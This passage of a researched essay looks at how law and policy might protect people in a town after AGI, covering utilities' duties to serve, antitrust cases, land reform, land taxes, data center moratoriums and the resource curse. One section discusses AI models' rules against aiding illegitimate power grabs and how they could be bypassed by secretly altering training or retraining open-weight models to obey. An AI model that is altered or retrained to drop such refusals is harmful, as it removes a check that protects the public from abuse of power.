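Utilities today usually need a regulator's permission to stop serving customers, which closes part of the gap. But regulators can't make a company serve people at a loss indefinitely. In *Brooks-Scanlon Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled that Louisiana could not force a lumber company to keep running a railroad that lost money, even if its sawmills were profitable. In the earlier example, a water main costs $3 million a year to run and the residents can pay $2 million. A state that ordered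 the owner to serve them would have to find the other $1 million. Regulators often cover such shortfalls by having the utility charge its other customers slightly more, as they long did to pay for rural phone lines, but this works only if the company has enough other customers.

The duty to serve also gives customers little protection against being outbid. A fair rate has to cover the utility's costs, which rise if AI owners drive up the wholesale price of electricity.

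### Antitrust and refusals to supply

American companies may generally choose their customers. The Justice Department traces this rule to a 1919 Supreme Court decision, which made an exception for companies that refuse a customer in order to create or keep a monopoly.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) is the best precedent for a town that wants its own supply. Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 of the 510 towns in its market in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its contracts with four of them ran out, residents voted to set up their own systems. Otter Tail refused to sell the towns wholesale power or carry other suppliers' power over its lines, and it sponsored lawsuits. A town could not sell bonds to pay for a new system until its lawyer confirmed that no litigation threatened the bonds, so even a weak case could stop the project.

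The court upheld an order that made Otter Tail sell the towns power and carry power for them, but only at rates that covered its costs. Three of the seven judges who took part disagreed because they thought antitrust law was the wrong tool for an industry that regulators already supervised. By the time of the order, Elbow Lake, Minnesota, had built its own generating plant, and Hankinson, North Dakota, had given up and renewed Otter Tail's contract. In the 25 years to 1970, twelve towns had fought over whether to replace Otter Tail, and only three did so.

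In *Verizon v. Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2004) made such orders harder to get. Verizon's rivals needed its phone network, and a customer of one rival complained that Verizon was handling their requests for access badly. The Court rejected the claim partly because Verizon had never dealt with these rivals voluntarily. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which an Aspen ski company had stopped selling a joint ticket with a competitor, and it put even that case "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. It also said it had never recognized the *essential facilities doctrine*, the idea that a monopolist must share something that rivals cannot do without. Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision* explains that the doctrine would not have helped the customer anyway, because a 1996 statute already required Verizon to share its network.

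Under *Trinko*, an owner who has never sold to a town is therefore safer from antitrust liability than one who sold to it for years and then stopped. A statute can avoid this problem. In 1935 Congress considered requiring every utility to carry power for anyone who reasonably asked, but dropped the clause. Federal regulators imposed a similar rule in 1996, and rules like it let Liberty, the Lake Tahoe utility, look for a new supplier and still use NV Energy's wires.

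European courts start from their own strict test. Oscar Bronner, who published a small Austrian newspaper, wanted to pay a much larger publisher to deliver it through the only nationwide home-delivery network. In 1998 the European Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company has to share only if its refusal would eliminate all competition from the person asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. Bronner failed because he could use the post or newsstands. He would also have had to show that a second delivery network would be unprofitable even for a paper as large as his rival's, not just for one as small as his.

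The same court relaxed this test in February 2025 for platforms that outsiders already use. Google had refused to let the energy company Enel run its app for finding charging stations on Android Auto, Google's system for car displays. Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million. The court held that Enel didn't have to prove Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had built it for other companies' apps as well as its own. Google could refuse if the app was a security risk or technically impossible to support. Otherwise it had to write the necessary software within a reasonable time, and could ask Enel to pay a fair share of the cost.

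A town that ran its own medical software might benefit from this ruling if it needed to connect to a dominant company's platform. But if the owner had kept the platform closed from the beginning, the town would still have to meet the stricter *Bronner* test. Antitrust law is also limited in how much it can help people who simply need a service, because it protects competition. Otter Tail's towns won because they were trying to replace it as a seller, which a household that can't afford water is not trying to do.

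### Attempts to compel AI companies

Officials who tried to compel AI companies in 2025 and 2026 mostly did so to benefit the government itself or rival businesses. In December 2025, for example, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept other companies' AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its models. The law behind the threat was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put government orders first (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic instead of compelling it to supply the military. In September an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).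 Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The Defense Production Act could help ordinary people. President Biden used it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production during a shortage. But only the president can start the process, and a town has no right to demand it.

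A bill in Congress would make developers of the most advanced models give the National Security Agency access for testing and would fine those that refuse at least $100,000 a day, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. It would not oblige anyone to serve the public. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed rules closer to a duty to serve. Like the rules for utilities, these would stop the owners of chips, cloud computing and leading models from discriminating between customers.

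### Waters held in trust

In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, along Chicago's waterfront. Four years later it took the land back. The railroad still claimed to own it, so the state sued, and in *Illinois Central Railroad Co. v. Illinois* (1892) the Supreme Court ruled that the legislature could cancel the grant. Under the *public trust doctrine*, a state holds navigable waters and the land beneath them so that the public can travel, trade and fish there. It may let someone build a wharf, but it can't give away control of a whole harbor.

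The doctrine is unusually useful against a rich owner because the state can reclaim control without paying the market price. It can also apply to old water rights. Since the 1940s, Los Angeles had been taking water under state permits from streams that feed Mono Lake. In 1983 California's Supreme Court ruled that the state could reconsider those rights to protect the lake, and in 1994 regulators cut how much the city could take.

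But the doctrine covers little of what people need. In most states it applies to navigable waters and their shores, and it does not cover farmland, electricity or software. Each state decides how far it extends. Even on rivers, it protects navigation, fish and sometimes scenery more than household water supply. It could stop an AI owner from draining the river beside the town, but residents would still need their own right to pump water from it.

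### Hawaii's forced sales to tenants

Hawaii went further than any of these cases by making large landowners sell to their tenants. In the mid-1960s, the federal and state governments owned nearly 49% of the state's land and 72 private owners held another 47%, according to the Federalist Society. That left 4% for everyone else. Princeton University's *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* puts the private owners' share at more than 90% because it counts only private land. The figures agree, because 47% of all the land is about 92% of the 51% that governments did not own.

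The concentration of land ownership in Hawaii dated back to the chiefs of the Hawaiian kingdom. Many families owned their house but held the land under it on a long lease. *The Political Economy of Urban Land Reform in Hawaii (2016)* finds that 26% of Honolulu's single-family homes were on leased land in the mid-1960s. It attributes the leasing mainly to federal taxes and legal limits on sales by large estates, so the owners were not simply holding out for more money.

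Legislators believed the concentration was inflating prices, and in 1967 they passed the Land Reform Act. It covered tenants with houses on tracts of at least five acres. Once 25 tenants on a tract applied, or half of them if that was fewer, the state's housing authority could hold a hearing on whether buying the land would serve the public. If the authority went ahead, it bought the land at a price set by negotiation or by a court, and sold the lots to the tenants. It could lend a tenant up to 90% of the price. Owners also paid less tax on a forced sale than on a voluntary one, which removed one of their reasons for refusing to sell.

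The landowners argued that the state was taking property from one private person to give it to another, while the Constitution allows takings only for "public use". A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984). The Court asked only whether the transfer was rationally related to a conceivable public purpose, and it decided that breaking up a land oligopoly qualified. It left the legislature to judge whether the law would achieve that purpose.

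By 1991 only 3.6% of Honolulu's single-family homes were still on leased land, so the law did turn tenants into owners, but it did not make houses cheap. The median price of a single-family home there reached a then-record $700,000 in 2015, according to the economist Sumner La Croix in *New Perspectives on Honolulu’s High Housing Prices*. Hawaii's prices were already above the mainland's in 1950. La Croix blames the high prices on a shortage of buildable land, strict regulation and the islands' appeal to newcomers, according to Civil Beat's *Living Hawaii* (2015).

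Prices might have risen even more without the law, but there is little reason to think it slowed them much, because changing who owns the ground under a house creates no new land. The law helped people who already had a lease, but not apartment renters or people who arrived later. In the imaginary town, a similar law would protect residents who already occupied land that an AI company had bought, but would do little for their landless neighbors.

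The largest owner was the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust that was set up by a Hawaiian princess and pays for the education of Native Hawaiian children. A measure against concentrated ownership can therefore hit an owner who already uses the rent for the public. *The Truth About Midkiff Justifies Kelo's Reversal* (Saxer, 2025) finds that two of the main briefs on the landowners' side devoted only three short paragraphs and a few footnotes to the effect on Native Hawaiian land.

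A power broad enough to transfer a data center's land to residents can also be used against them. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court relied on *Midkiff* when it let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private development. More than 40 states have since restricted such takings, though some of the restrictions are weak. In a state without strong limits, officials could take residents' houses to make room for a data center.

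### Who pays when land is worth a hundred times more

Hawaii's landowners got market value for their land, and in practice their tenants paid all of it. Those tenants had wages and could borrow, but people without wages could not buy land this way, especially if AI had multiplied its price.

A government that takes land must usually pay what it is worth on the day it takes it. American courts leave out any increase in value caused by the project the land is being taken for, but not an increase caused by AI. Suppose the town of 10,000 wants 1,000 acres of farmland that a machine-run company owns, and the price has risen from $6,000 an acre before AGI to $600,000. The land would cost $600 million. If the town borrowed that at 5%, it would owe $30 million in interest every year, three times its residents' total income of $10 million.

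The last row of the table adds a 90% tax on the increase in land rent. An acre that earned $300 a year now earns $30,000, and the tax takes $26,730 of that, leaving the owner $3,270. If land still sells for 20 times the rent its owner keeps, a buyer would pay about $65,400 for the acre.

| | Price per acre | Price of 1,000 acres | Yearly interest per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | $6,000 | $6 million | $30 |
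| After a hundredfold rise | $600,000 | $600 million | $3,000 |
| After the rise, with the tax | $65,400 | $65.4 million | $327 |

The tax would also pay for the land. If the county had another 99,000 acres like these, it would collect about $2.6 billion a year, far more than the whole purchase price. Courts treat taxes differently from seizures, so the county would not have to compensate the owners for the tax. The company would still receive more than ten times what its land was worth before AGI.

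Buyers could object that Henry George's tax takes land value they have already paid for. Hale pointed out that a tax on future increases in land value avoids this objection, because nobody has yet paid for those increases. Once land has sold at the higher price, its buyers can object again, so governments that want to use this method should pass the tax early or buy the land while it costs $6,000 an acre.

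Cohen thought that governments didn't always owe owners compensation. His examples were American slaveholders, whose claims he ranked below those of the people they had enslaved, and brewers who lost their business under Prohibition. He still recommended paying in most cases, because sudden losses make everyone feel insecure. Hale noticed that the law compensates only some losses. A worker can spend years learning a skill and get nothing when it becomes worthless, though the loss may hurt her as much as losing a field would. After AGI, a surgeon could lose her income without compensation and then pay taxes to buy out a landowner at a price that AI had raised.

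The form of a rule can also determine who pays. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop to support prices. By the same reasoning, if an American law required AI owners to give the public a tenth of their computing power, taxpayers might have to pay for it, whereas a tax worth the same amount would not require compensation.

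### Rules that reserve land, electricity and water

Zoning can protect land without the government buying it. In 1926 the Supreme Court let the village of Euclid, Ohio, keep industry off land without compensating the owner, who said it was worth $10,000 an acre for factories and $2,500 for houses. If the county had zoned the 1,000 acres for farming before AI companies wanted them, the land would probably still sell for roughly the price of a farm. The government would generally have to pay only if a rule left the owner with no valuable use of the land or interfered unusually severely with the owner's plans. But a future council can change the zoning, and zoning doesn't give residents without land the right to farm someone else's.

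Many American communities have used their power over land to pause data centers. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, counts more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states in early November 2026. New moratoriums fell from 73 in June to 28 in September, and the most common length is a year. A federal law signed on December 3 speeds up permits for infrastructure, but data centers rarely need federal permits, so most decisions stay with states and localities.

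New York is the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centers. The governor's order, in effect since July 14, 2026, halts those that would draw more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*) for up to a year (ABC News, 2026, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). In early December, a bill with stricter permanent rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes governors and state lawmakers as hesitant to follow New York.

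These measures allow time to write better rules. They don't set the lasting cap on AI's use of land or energy that Noah Smith had in mind, and they don't affect existing data centers. They also don't reserve anything for residents, who could still lose the electricity to a factory or a data center across the county line.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, requires data centers and other large users that are not critical to accept cuts first when the grid is so short of power that some customers must go without, Utility Dive reports. A separate voluntary program pays users of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand on at least 24 hours' notice, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

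In an emergency, the Texas grid operator can order a data center located next to its own generator to cut its power use by more than the generator produces. The state's regulator decided this on July 24, 2026, in its first case of this kind, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. The operator could, for example, order a 400-megawatt data center paired with a 250-megawatt generator to cut more than 250 megawatts. Regulators were still filling in other parts of the law in 2026. In March they voted to publish a draft rule on connecting large users, which would make those users disclose more and bear more of the financial risk of new power lines, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

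The Texas rule is valuable during a winter storm because it applies regardless of who can pay more. But it applies only in emergencies, so it doesn't help a household that can't afford its electricity bill in an ordinary month. Legislation proposed in Congress would go further by requiring data centers to secure enough generation for their own needs and forbidding them to divert electricity from plants that already serve consumers, PYMNTS reports. That would stop data centers from outbidding consumers for existing supply, though developers of new plants would still compete with everyone else for land and fuel.

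Water law includes both weak and strong versions of a reserve. Colorado's constitution gives households priority over other users when water is short, but the state's courts have held that a city using this preference must pay the farmer whose water it takes, so the compensation problem recurs. South Africa's National Water Act of 1998 instead sets aside water for basic human needs and for rivers before the government allocates any to farms or industry. The government has generally counted basic needs as 25 liters per person a day.

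At that rate, the town of 10,000 would have first claim on 250,000 liters a day, or about 66,000 gallons. That is a little over half of what the Lowell data center uses on a hot day, so an AI owner would hardly notice the loss. Per person, it is less than a tenth of what Americans use at home. A reserve this size would keep people alive but wouldn't let them irrigate crops or run a business, and they would still need pipes to deliver the water. To support a working no-AGI zone, the reserve would have to be many times larger, and it would be much easier to create before companies acquired rights to the water.

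### Treaties and foreign owners

International law recognizes a right to food, but it puts the duty on governments. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, has been in force since 1976. The UN committee that interprets it says governments must stop companies from depriving people of food, and must provide food to those who can't get it for themselves. But a hungry person can't use the treaty to sue an AI owner. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it.

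Domestic law can make the right more definite. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles up to three-quarters of the rural population and half of the urban population to subsidized grain, usually 5 kilograms per person a month. If the government fails to deliver the grain, it owes those entitled to it money instead. Farm laborers in the famine of 1876–78 had no such claim. The government buys the grain, so the program doesn't depend on what landowners are willing to give away.

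Foreign owners often have extra protection under investment treaties, which let them take a government to international arbitration. The French company Suez and its partners ran the water system in Buenos Aires when Argentina froze water rates in the economic crisis of 2001–02. Argentina defended itself partly by citing its people's right to water. The arbitrators replied that it had to respect both that right and the investors' treaty rights, and in 2015 they awarded the companies $405 million. A price cap that would be legal against a domestic water company can therefore be expensive for the government if the owner is foreign.

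A government also has less control over a service that comes from abroad. It can't take over a diagnostic model that runs on chips in another country the way it can take over a power plant inside its borders. It could fine the owner or ban the service, but a company that earns almost nothing from the country might leave. Hale saw a similar problem with natural resources in 1923. The government of the country that has them decides who gets them, and the outsiders who need them have no vote there.

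## Whether governments would still act for people whose work is not needed

A duty to serve, a land tax or a water reserve protects the town only while a government is willing to enforce it. Pessimists expect that willingness to fade after AGI, because governments would no longer depend on ordinary people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. The history of oil-rich countries partly supports this view, mainly for countries that were poor or undemocratic before the oil money came. Rich democracies have for generations supported people who can't work, but none has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody works.

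### A government that doesn't need its people

Suppose a government spends $10,000 a year for 13 years on a girl's education, and this raises her earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. If it taxes those extra earnings at 30%, it collects $240,000 on the $130,000 it spent, ignoring interest. After AGI, her education might add nothing to her earnings. Her parents could still vote for good schools, but the finance ministry would no longer recover the cost through her taxes.

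Pessimists think that governments and companies look after people partly because people bring in money and partly because people can threaten whoever is in charge by voting, striking or rebelling. AGI would remove the first reason and weaken the second. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would do no economic damage, and a government with cheap surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt.

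In political science, a *rentier state* is one that lives on income from resources rather than taxes on its people's work. Many such states have grown slowly and left most of their people poor, a pattern known as the *resource curse*. Some writers predict a similar but stronger *intelligence curse* from AI. Oil wells need some workers and eventually run dry, so a sensible ruler has a reason to educate people for other industries. A ruler whose machines could do everything, including the work of the ministries, would not have that reason.

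These writers suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of it in the average developed country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies supplied as large a share as oil does in those two countries, the pessimists would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Competition between countries might push the same way, since a government that supports its people has less to invest than a rival that doesn't. How much less depends on the price of land and energy. In the earlier example, once output had grown a hundredfold, the basics for everyone would take 0.33% of it if prices stayed the same, or 6.9% if land and energy prices rose as fast as output. If a country that reinvested all its output grew 30% a year, then after 20 years the economy of a country that provided the basics would be 1.5%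 smaller than its rival's in the first case and 27% smaller in the second. A government that feared a war might find a 27% gap hard to accept.

### Norway, Congo and Oman

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its government saves its oil income in a fund that was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value*. That is about 3.9 million kroner, or roughly $400,000, per resident. Investment returns have contributed more than twice as much to the fund as government deposits. The government limits its spending to about 3% of the fund a year over time, so that future generations benefit too, and expects the fund to pay for about 27% of its 2026 budget. Parliament approves the main decisions about risk.

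The Democratic Republic of Congo has copper, cobalt, good farmland and great hydroelectric potential, yet 81% of its people lived on less than $3 a day in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Democratic Republic of Congo*. Mining output grew by about 10% that year and the rest of the economy by 3%, but mining created few jobs. The BTI, an index that tracks political and economic change in developing countries, also finds that mineral exports produced growth without broad prosperity.

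This contrast is weak evidence about what resource income does by itself, because Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, while Congo has suffered decades of war and misrule. Norway is also far from the situation the pessimists describe. Nearly three-quarters of its budget still comes from sources other than the fund, and most Norwegian adults work and pay tax.

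The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog have studied a closer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. If so, rulers with unearned income don't have to neglect their people, but an AI-funded ruler with robot police might not have that fear.

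### What studies of oil and democracy found

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted how democratic it was five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. It used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and allowed for income, religion, the country's earlier score and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Depending on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Equal dependence on other minerals lowered it by 2.1 points, but exporting food and other crops did not lower it. Farming employs more people than mining and brings the state less money, so this difference fits the pessimists' reasoning well.

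Ross also calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year:

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

He saw no discernible harm to democracy in rich countries such as Norway, Britain and the United States. That is encouraging, but part of the reason is that the same oil income is a smaller share of a rich economy. Oil worth $500 per person transforms an economy where people earn $800 and matters much less where they earn $8,000. Norway's fuel exports were 13% of its economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Income from AGI could be a far larger share of a rich country's economy than oil has ever been of Norway's.

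Taxes seem to explain some of oil's effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue by taxing people and businesses were more democratic, and when Ross accounted for this, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. The usual explanation is that people who pay for a government demand a say in it. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted this for the Middle East, where heavy taxes had led to revolts but not demands for democracy.

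Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times. This kind of comparison helps to rule out the possibility that a country has both oil and a dictator because of its earlier history. Haber and Menaldo made similar comparisons in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), with data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. They judged that of 53 countries that relied on resources, 45 had benefited or been unaffected and at most eight had suffered.

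Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. Since about 1980, countries without much oil have become democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Many oil countries also became more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had observed, but they fell behind the countries without oil.

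Andersen and Ross are more convincing, because it makes little sense to look for the effects of oil money on governments that weren't receiving it. Kristopher Ramsay used a different method and also found that oil harms democracy. He looked at changes in the world oil price caused by natural disasters elsewhere, which were unrelated to a country's own politics. But Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse may exist only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource wealth helped them industrialize, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

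Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, so it is a weak guide to whether a rich democracy would collapse. But if the harm from oil began once governments controlled the money, a government that supports its people by heavily taxing AI companies may also stop depending on those people. Who receives the money may matter as much as how much the government raises.

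### Pensioners, disabled people and foreigners

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support old and disabled people, and this support need not end. They compare the arrangement to ordinary tax collection. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organize against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. They keep paying partly because the same courts would pursue them if they stopped. This enforcement doesn't depend on whether the people who receive the money work.

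Pensioners aren't a perfect test, though, because most of them used to work. Workers also have selfish reasons to vote for pensions: they expect to grow old, and without pensions many would have to support their parents. An AI owner wouldn't expect to become poor. People who have been disabled since birth are a better test, since many have never had a job and rich countries support them anyway. But they are a small enough group that countries can afford to support them, and most have relatives who work and vote.

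Government payments can continue even when most voters don't work. In Italy, slightly less than half of people aged 15 and over have a job, and the government spends about 16% of the country's output on pensions, one of the highest shares in the world. But Italian workers still pay for much of that spending, and the government could not run the country without them.

Governments' support for people seems to depend more on whether they can vote than on whether they have been useful. Rich countries spend about 8% of their output on public pensions and around 0.3% on foreign aid, although the world's poorest people need the money more. Foreigners can't vote in the donor countries, but people also feel more obligation to their fellow citizens than to foreigners, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each reason explains the difference in spending.

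In a democracy after AGI, people without capital could easily outvote the owners, but it is less clear whether elections would still decide what governments do. Trammell and Ho note that democracy and welfare states spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because literate workers in cities could organize strikes if elites ignored them. War may also have contributed. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the army.

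The end of conscription is some evidence that a right may outlast the need that helped to create it, at least for a few decades. France, Spain, Italy and Germany stopped drafting young men between the 1990s and 2011. Nobody lost the vote as a result, and pensions and health care did not disappear. However, those governments still needed their people as workers and taxpayers, and AGI would end every such need within a fairly short time.

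### Voters against data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. It won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Voters approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones, including four in Ohio that apply only to data centers using more than 25 megawatts.

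People tend to force a vote where feelings are already strong, so the data center measures were not a random sample of American opinion. But opposition is broad in at least one large state, Ohio, where 71% of people favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). By August, local opposition had already disrupted the plans of the world's richest companies and brought President Trump to the industry's defense, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

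So ordinary voters can still beat very rich companies on a question they care about, even when the president is on the other side. But their power is already limited, because some of the questions were only advisory and a company that loses in one Ohio town can apply to another. Like the local moratoriums, the votes reserved nothing for residents.

The results can't show what would happen after AGI, because voters in 2026 had wages, paid taxes and could hire lawyers. The companies also needed local permits, and local governments needed local taxpayers. A better test would be a vote that took something valuable from AI owners in a place where the government got most of its income from AI, but no such place exists yet.

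### Orders that nobody could refuse

An owner with a legal right to exclude people has always needed other people to enforce it. In 1880 Charles Boycott, who managed a lord's estate in the west of Ireland, tried to evict tenants who wanted lower rents. His laborers walked out and local shops refused to serve him, which is the origin of the word "boycott". About 50 volunteers came from the north to bring in his crops, guarded by roughly a thousand soldiers and police. The operation cost about £10,000 and saved crops worth about £500, and Boycott left Ireland that winter.

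Robots that could dig turnips and guard the field would have made those refusals pointless. Owners of robot guards also wouldn't have to worry, as the Otmoor magistrates did, about soldiers befriending villagers. Quieter refusals would disappear too. Today an engineer can decline to close the valve on a town's water, a bailiff can give a family another week, and a clerk can tell a newspaper about an unlawful order. Individual acts like these rarely stop a determined government, but they make cruelty slower, more expensive and harder to hide.

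If machines did this work, refusal would depend on the few people who train the machines or give them orders, and on any rules built into the machines. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize or keep power illegitimately. The company reasons that such attempts used to need the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and employees, and it wants Claude's refusal to be a similar check. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its Model Spec, a comparable document, that it would not allow people to use its models for mass surveillance or to exclude others on a large scale.

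Such rules could matter a lot if models followed them reliably, because one well-trained model could refuse in every office at once. But if the training failed or somebody secretly changed it, the fault would also appear in every office. An owner could also avoid the rules by using a different model. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialized ones don't fully fit it. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model to obey. A government could punish a developer whose models refused its orders, much as the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic when they disagreed about military use.

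Even if AI models followed these rules perfectly, people would still need protection against lawful neglect, because the rules are mainly a defense against coups and secret abuses. Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by criteria such as whether someone gained it through a fair process, answers to courts and a free press, and acts openly. An elected parliament that voted in public to end payments to people without property might meet all of these criteria. A model could then help carry out the evictions that followed without breaking any rule about illegitimate power.

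### Protection that people could set up early

According to Trammell and Ho, the proposals for sharing income from AI differ mainly in how much control they give people over the capital that earns it. People with more control depend less on a government's continuing goodwill.

| Proposal | What a resident would have | How she could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | A regular cash payment | The government cuts it or lets prices outrun it |
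| Public wealth fund | A vote over who runs the fund | The government spends the fund or keeps the returns |
| Universal basic capital | Her own shares | She sells them, or a new law cancels them |
| Capital with off switches | Shares and a way to stop some machines | Owners bypass the switches or build machines without them |

Cash is the simplest benefit to pay and lets people buy what they need, though according to Growiec and colleagues, no country has yet adopted a permanent universal basic income. They warn that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. Suppose the government pays everyone $5,000 a year, enough for the basics today, and output grows tenfold in nine years. If the $1,000 that each person spends on land and energy rises with output and their other spending stays the same, the basics will cost $14,000. A payment set at a third of output per person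 would have grown from $5,000 to $50,000. Owners would have good reason to lobby for slower increases, and people with no other income would have little power to resist.

A public fund is safer in one respect, because it receives dividends wherever the companies move. Alaska has run one on oil money since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of a little over $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later. This is a fairly mild warning, because the residents were voters in a rich democracy and most households had other income.

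*Universal basic capital* would give each person income-earning assets. At a 4% yield, each person would need $125,000 in shares to receive $5,000 a year. Providing this to 340 million Americans would cost $42.5 trillion, roughly a quarter of what American households own. If share prices and dividends later rose tenfold, $12,500 each today would eventually provide the same income, at a total cost of $4.25 trillion. This is a strong reason to start early. A broad mix of shares would be safer, because people who received shares in the wrong companies might end up with very little.

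Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Russia's experience supports them. In 1992 the government gave almost every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. Many people badly needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of investors ended up with much of Russian industry. The drawback of a ban on sales is that someone who needed an expensive operation couldn't sell her shares to pay for it.

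Basic capital would also partly address the problem that Ross's results raise. If AI income went to citizens first, a government that wanted some of it would have to tax citizens, and would again have a reason to listen to them. With a public fund or a tax on AI companies, the money would reach the government first.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the government might not just pay people in cash and let them buy shares themselves. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, a benefit that individual buyers would tend to ignore. Finally, small investors often can't buy into private companies, while a large public fund could.

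The most unusual proposal would let citizens switch off some of the machines. Strikes give workers power because they stop production, and the switches would give people without jobs a similar power. If each of the town's 10,000 residents could stop equipment that produced $10,000 a year, one resident acting alone would be only a nuisance, but all of them together could withhold $100 million of output a year. That might deter a company from cutting off the town's water.

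Trammell and Ho present this partly as an illustration and acknowledge immense risks if it were done badly. A hacker who took over the switches could shut down hospitals or power plants. One precaution would be to exclude essential services and require a few thousand residents to agree before anything stopped, much like a strike vote. The switches would be useless if owners could quickly replace the equipment, so a law would have to cover new machines too. A government that had turned against the residents could repeal that law. Every proposal in the table still depends to some degree on a cooperative government. But once people hold switches or shares, reversing the policy is slower and harder than cutting next year's budget.

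### What to tax when capital can leave

All these proposals need money or assets from somebody, and a basic income changes inequality mostly through the taxes that pay for it. Suppose one owner earns $1 million a year and nine neighbors earn $1,000 each. If all ten received $5,000 from an outside source, the gap between the owner and a neighbor would still be $999,000. If the owner paid the full $50,000 in tax instead, the gap would narrow to $949,000.

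In Growiec and colleagues' model, a tax on AI software, such as a charge on the text that models process, helps at first but eventually raises little, because software's share of income shrinks toward zero. They favor either basic capital or taxes on hardware that fund a basic income, which would grow with capital income. That conclusion depends on their prediction that hardware will be the scarcest input. A government unsure of that prediction could tax income from all kinds of capital, so that it would raise some revenue whichever kind turned out to be scarce.

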